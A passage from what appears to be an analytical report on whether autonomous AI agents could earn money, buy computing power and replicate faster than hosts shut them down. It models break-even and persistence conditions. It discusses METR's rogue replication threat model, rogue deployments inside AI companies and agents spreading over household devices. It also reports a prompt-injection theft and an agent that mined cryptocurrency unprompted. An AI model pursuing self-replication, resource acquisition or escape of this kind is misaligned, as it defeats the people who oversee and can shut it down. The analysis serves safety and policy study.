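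Later work uses friction to explain why agents cannot yet do all of this. Grey and Segerie (2025) write in the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* that agents still fall short mainly on identity checks, lasting deployments and realistic security measures. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) also singles out identity verification. Both appear to draw on AISI's RepliBench results, so together they amount to one piece of evidence.

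Grey and Segerie are not reassured by the gap, because they think the remaining barriers could fall within a few generations of models. An obstacle can stop working because agents learn to get past it or because businesses offer a route that avoids it. Suppose agents will be able to pass the light identity checks at most server hosts by 2029. If hosts start serving unidentified agents in 2027, native access removes two years of delay, but if they wait until 2030, it removes none, because agents could already pass the checks.

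The argument also assumes that the agent has to look for a helper. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between people who release self-replicating agents on purpose and agents that replicate on their own initiative. Someone in the first group can lend the agent a name and a bank account. Friction does little to stop such an agent, though it may create a record of the owner's name. Agents acting on their own initiative face further barriers, and the paper notes that AISI reported no spontaneous attempts at replication in its evaluations.

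### What an agent has to earn

Qu and colleagues' *Self-Sovereign Agent* gives the most detailed account of how an agent could support itself. It sets out four levels. An agent has a sponsor at Level 1, covers its own costs at Level 2 and copies itself onto new machines at Level 3. At Level 4, it also rewrites its strategies and code when platforms change their rules or a source of income ends. Qu and colleagues argue that the ingredients of all four levels already exist, though they admit that an agent that modifies itself can break things that used to work.

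An agent reaches Level 2 when it can hold and spend money and meets the break-even condition:

E[R] ≥ C

E[R] is the agent's expected revenue over some period, such as a week. C is its operating cost over the same period, including model calls, tools, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts.

Some reported figures are close to this line. One developer wrote that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The Chinese company MiniMax reports that one of its models can run for about a dollar an hour, or $168 a week. An agent with that income and that running cost would have about $32 a week left for servers, tools and mistakes. The two figures describe different systems, and the first comes from a LinkedIn post, so they show only that margins could be thin enough for friction to matter.

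The formula has no separate term for friction, but we can add one:

E[R] ≥ C + F

F is what the agent spends or loses to get access that an identified person would get almost free. It includes payments to helpers, the cost of replacing accounts that platforms have closed, and sales lost because customers want to know whom they are paying. The invented weekly figures below show what happens when F falls from $200 to $20.

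| Agent | Revenue | Operating cost | Result if F is $200 | Result if F is $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent freelancer | $400 | $250 | Loses $50 | Gains $130 |
| Poor freelancer | $150 | $250 | Loses $300 | Loses $120 |
| Successful swindler | $2,000 | $250 | Gains $1,550 | Gains $1,730 |

Cheaper access changes the result only for the competent freelancer. The poor freelancer would lose money even if access were free, and the swindler was already making a profit. In general, a fall in friction makes an activity profitable only when its revenue minus operating cost lies between the new friction cost and the old one, here $20 and $200.

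General friction is therefore most effective against an agent doing modestly profitable honest work, which is probably not the agent people most want to stop. Friction aimed at crime, such as banks' fraud checks, could make the swindle unprofitable. If those checks raised the swindler's friction cost to $1,900 a week, the swindler would lose $150 a week.

Revenue would probably fall too, because delegated agents would also find it easier to sell their work, and more competition would lower prices. Qu and colleagues expect replicating agents to push down pay for standardised digital tasks. If prices fell by 40 percent, the competent freelancer would earn $240 and lose $30 a week even with cheap access. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent trying to maximise revenue may discover that illicit work pays better. The incentive to do such work would grow if honest work paid less.

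Agents that already hold their own wallets are far from financially secure. Qu and colleagues say that most depend on a single source of income, typically issuing novelty cryptocurrencies. They expect the first self-funding agents to share revenue with their developers, either through a common wallet or through a kind of tax on each copy's surplus. Investigators could look for a developer who takes a share, and a developer with a common wallet could stop the agents by emptying it. Early "self-sovereign" agents may therefore turn out to be delegated agents whose owners stay anonymous.

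### Copies have to outlast the shutdowns

To survive for long, an agent must also meet the persistence condition:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

The number of copies grows only if copies start new ones faster than hosts or authorities shut them down. Suppose the competent freelancer gains $130 a week and a new copy costs $260 to set up. Each copy can then pay for another every two weeks, a rate of 0.5 a week. If hosts close copies after ten days on average, the takedown rate is 0.7 a week, so the number of copies halves about every three and a half weeks and the agent dies out despite being profitable. If copies last three weeks on average, their number doubles about every four weeks.

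To keep replicating, an agent needs each copy to run for longer than it takes to earn the price of a replacement. Hosts that respond quickly to abuse can therefore contain it even if payment is easy. The swindler would be harder to contain because its surplus of $1,550 a week could pay for about six new copies a week. Hosts would have to close each copy within about 28 hours, though they would have longer once copies began competing for the same victims and each earned less.

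Qu and colleagues consider the objection that cloud companies and governments could prevent such agents. They reply that central control affects how common the agents are, not whether they exist. They also think that rare agents could matter, as early malware and botnets did. The comparison holds for agents that meet the persistence condition, because their numbers grow. A few agents that cover their costs with income from blog posts but lose copies faster than they can replace them would matter little.

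### METR found no decisive barrier

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in November 2024, examined whether agents that nobody controls could earn money, obtain computing power and avoid shutdown on a large scale. It found no decisive barrier, even though such agents would have no legal standing. METR thought capable agents could probably get past ordinary identity checks on buyers of computing power. It calculated that 5 percent of the proceeds from one common type of email fraud would be hundreds of millions of dollars a year. After consulting specialists, it concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their machines.

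If METR is right, friction protects people less than assumed in the argument. Opening native routes would then also add less danger, because the most capable agents could manage without them.

One reason to doubt METR's conclusion is that a plan can face no decisive barrier and still be unlikely to work. If replication takes six steps and an agent has an 80 percent chance of completing each, it completes all six only about 26 percent of the time. It could try again, but every failed attempt gives someone another chance to notice. Another reason is that METR was describing agents more competent than any that existed in 2024.

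A large population of agents would also be easier for investigators to find, because it would pay more bills, create more network traffic and leave more victims. Governments might find it easier to control sales of advanced chips, which few companies make, than to prevent fraud. However, many countries already have plenty of computing power, and a small group of agents needs only one seller who asks few questions. Governments could probably keep such agents from obtaining a large share of the world's computing power, but eliminating the last few would be very hard.

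### Agents that need no money

Some ways of replicating don't depend on the market. Zhou and Freeman studied whether small models could spread across poorly secured household devices, such as smart ovens and television boxes. An agent that took over such devices would pay nothing for computing power, so it could keep running without an income. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match the stronger models' success in simplified tests by the end of 2026, and working replicators may be possible soon after.

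Zhou and Freeman expect such a population to double within days and to have no central point where someone could switch it off. If it doubled every five days when left alone, owners and manufacturers would have to clean infected devices within about a week on average to stop it growing. Payment rules and identity checks would not help. According to The Express Tribune's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic recommends strengthening systems so that such agents cannot spread easily.

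*Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that depend much more on outside services. A few text files define such an agent, which runs on another company's language model. The files are far easier to copy than a model's weights, but every copy of the agent needs access to a model, so the model's provider can cut off many copies at once if it can tell which of its customers are copies. Identity checks at model providers would do more to contain this kind of agent than checks at banks.

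An agent inside an AI company may not need to buy anything. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents deployed inside leading AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which agents run without people's knowledge.

### What cryptocurrency adds

Marino and Juels (2025), in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors*, argue that access to cryptocurrency allows agents to cause harm in ways that access to ordinary money does not. They describe three:

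- *Autonomy*: no bank can halt or reverse the agent's payments.
- *Anonymity*: investigators may be unable to link a wallet to a particular agent, or even to tell that an agent controls it.
- *Automaticity*: a smart contract can pay a stranger as soon as that person meets its conditions, so people can work for an agent they have no reason to trust.

Automatic execution affects the friction argument most directly, because it makes helpers easier to find. People may hesitate to work for an anonymous client who could refuse to pay, but they can check in advance that a smart contract holds the money.

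Marino and Juels give the example of an agent that is told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings and launches a pyramid scheme as a smart contract. The contract can continue to attract victims even if someone shuts the agent down. They say developers should treat access to cryptocurrency as a dangerous capability in itself, since an agent can exchange the currency for computing power and other resources.

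Their claim that nobody can intervene is too strong for most of the payments agents make today, and they acknowledge several gaps in it. Exchanges can check customers who convert cryptocurrency to ordinary money, and stablecoin issuers can freeze tokens, including the USDC that most x402 payments use. Blockchain records are also public, which allowed Ling and colleagues to find groups of linked wallets. But a freeze comes only after someone has spotted the harm, and linking wallets doesn't by itself identify who owns them.

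A critic could say that these are familiar blockchain crimes committed by software instead of people. Marino and Juels reply that agents can operate at a much larger scale and may pursue goals that nobody gave them. The criticism seems fair for fraud, since human swindlers have used cryptocurrency for years. It is less convincing for loss of control, because an independent agent without cryptocurrency may have no means of payment, while a human criminal could still use cash or a friend's bank account.

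### Safeguards that native systems can include

People can still use agents that are kept out of native systems by giving them a card number and a password. The agent then has as much authority as its owner, who may have to cancel the card to stop it.

A native system can give the agent less authority and keep better records. For example, Stripe sets a default cap of $100 a month per provider, and AP2 uses signed conditions. Suppose a prompt-injection attack reaches 10,000 shopping agents and succeeds against 2 percent of them, or 200. If each of those agents can spend $2,000 on its owner's card, the attackers could take $400,000. A $100 cap on each agent would limit the loss to $20,000.

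Gong proposes a set of checks called Know Your Agent. A firm would have to know who operates an agent, which wallets and keys it controls, how much it may transfer, what records it keeps and how to revoke its authority. The firm would also have to keep monitoring the agent, because its model or tools may change. The person or company behind the agent would remain legally accountable. Delaware's proposed AI company would combine similar records with a legal entity that injured parties could sue.

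Under the registration scheme in *Law at the Speed of AI*, a copy that an agent makes of itself counts as an agent, so it would also need a credential. If the scheme worked, revoking an agent's credential would be much faster than closing its accounts one by one. But an agent could still deal with organisations outside the scheme, a limit the paper acknowledges.

Services can also give agents native access while keeping some obstacles. *RADAR* (2026), which proposes a way to score how easily agents can use government websites, recommends making public information such as fees and eligibility rules easier for agents to reach. It does not extend this advice to logins, payments and identity checks, where friction often serves a purpose. For sites that want to admit some agents, it suggests limiting the rate of requests and challenging suspicious behaviour instead of blocking all automation.

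These safeguards are better at preventing harm than at repairing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that infrastructure for detecting and remedying agents' harmful behaviour is less mature, and warns that companies may not adopt common standards. AP2 is also weak on repair, because it leaves open who pays for an agent's mistake.

Supporters of native access also argue that refusing agents pushes them onto anonymous systems. *The Agent Economy* calls the identity requirements of conventional finance insurmountable for autonomous agents and recommends blockchains because anyone who generates a cryptographic key can take part. But agents are unlikely to all respond to refusal in the same way. A shopper whose agent cannot use a shop's native route will usually let it use the website, as Comet's users did on Amazon, rather than switch to cryptocurrency.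 An independent agent needs an anonymous system whether or not banks admit delegated agents, because it cannot pass a bank's identity check.

Refusing to give agents an identified way to pay could still help independent agents indirectly. If honest firms can buy data for their agents only through anonymous wallets, more sellers will accept such wallets, and an independent agent can buy from the same sellers. Its payments will also be harder to distinguish from those of ordinary customers. If there were a good identified route, honest firms would use it, and investigators would have fewer anonymous payments to examine.

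### Which case holds for which agents

The case for native systems is stronger for delegated agents. Their owners can already give them access, so friction mostly makes these agents slower and less reliable, while a native route can limit their spending and show who is responsible. Malicious owners remain a problem, but a name on the account gives the police someone to investigate. An agent's developer can also be sued. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that it had developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

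Marino and Juels' warnings apply more to independent agents. An independent agent has no owner whose authority a court can revoke and no assets outside its wallet. Spending limits help only if somebody other than the agent sets them. An anonymous native route therefore removes an obstacle without adding a safeguard, and x402 with an unidentified wallet is already such a route. This is a reason to treat the two kinds of access differently. For example, anyone could buy a cent's worth of data anonymously, but a large server rental would require a responsible person.

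A rule like that would block some harmless buyers, and Qu and colleagues would say that a determined agent could find a host in another country. But they also propose monitoring unusual purchases of computing power and adding economic friction to fully automated activity. Such measures could still raise costs and speed up shutdowns enough for many agents to fail the break-even or persistence condition.

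### Which obstacles go first

If the estimated dates for the United States are right, the obstacles to buying things would disappear for an independent agent long before it could have a company or a bank account.

| What the agent needs | Main obstacle today | When a native route removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Data and small online services | Few sellers accept x402 | 2025, at sellers that do |
| An income in stablecoins | Few customers buy from unidentified sellers | 2025 for x402 sales, but demand is small |
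| Computing power | Most hosts require an account | 2027–2030 (90% chance by 2050) |
| Persistence | Each new machine requires another rental | About the same time as computing power |
| Ordinary online accounts | Bot checks and identity checks | 2029–2048 (20% chance by 2050) |
| A company with no human in charge | Unsettled company law | 2029–2048 (25% chance by 2050) |
| A bank account | Banks must identify a person in control | Only if the ownership rule changes |

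It is bad for safety if agents can use payments before they can use company law, because an agent could then pay for new machines years before it could have a legal entity for its victims to sue. LoPucki worried about companies with no human controller, but an agent that can rent servers with stablecoins does not need a company in order to replicate.

#### Fraud

Fraud is the first of these harms to lose its friction, because agents can already make payments that no bank can reverse. The main obstacle to fraud is often the victim's own caution. A person at a checkout may notice that a shop looks suspicious, but has no chance to do so when an agent buys while they are asleep. Marino and Juels report that attackers tricked one agent into sending them about $100,000 in cryptocurrency. In another case, an agent sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip, with no attacker involved.

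*SoK* (2026), a survey of security in agent commerce, adds that money-laundering rules depend on the account holder being human. If an agent controls a wallet, it may be unclear who the customer is, and a chain of payments between agents could conceal the final recipient. Native systems can reduce this risk by attaching the responsible person's identity to each payment. Delegated payments will probably not become common before 2030, so card networks and banks have time to build such protections. x402 users need them now because they already pay without chargebacks.

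#### Loss of control

The important obstacle to loss of control is the difficulty agents have in getting computing power, and native routes will probably remove it between 2027 and 2030. Agents may not start replicating then, because an agent would also have to try to replicate, have a model it could run, earn more than it spent, and start copies faster than hosting companies shut them down. Native access helps most with spending, somewhat with earning, and hardly at all with obtaining a model's weights.

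An agent can also misuse computing power without buying it. Marino and Juels describe a case in which researchers at Alibaba discovered that an agent they were developing had begun mining cryptocurrency without being told to, apparently on computers they had already given it. Security inside AI companies and on household devices may therefore matter more in the next few years than whether agents can rent servers openly. Identity checks on large rentals would still be useful because they would leave an escaped agent fewer places to go.

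#### Gradual loss of human economic influence

Agents could also weaken people's control of the economy without breaking any rule. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they need people's work and participation. If AI replaces both, people may lose influence even if every system does what its owner asked. Grey and Segerie classify such harms as systemic, meaning they do not require any single AI system to behave badly.

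Friction slows this process by keeping people involved in routine decisions. Suppose a firm's staff approve 1,000 purchases a month and spend two minutes on each. Letting an agent buy alone would save the firm about 33 hours a month, which is a good reason to do it. After several years, though, the staff might no longer know the suppliers or be able to tell when the agent was choosing badly. Qu and colleagues add that agents could become employers, since platforms already let them hire people for physical tasks.

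The owner of a delegated agent still receives its profit and can decide how to spend it, though workers whose jobs disappear may get nothing. An independent agent could keep its earnings, in which case no person would control the money. But independent agents are unlikely to make even a tenth of online purchases by 2050, so delegated agents will probably have more influence.

Spending limits and logs would do little to slow this change, because every purchase would be lawful and within its limit. The change depends more on how willing people are to let agents decide for them, and Forrester's survey suggests that most are still reluctant.
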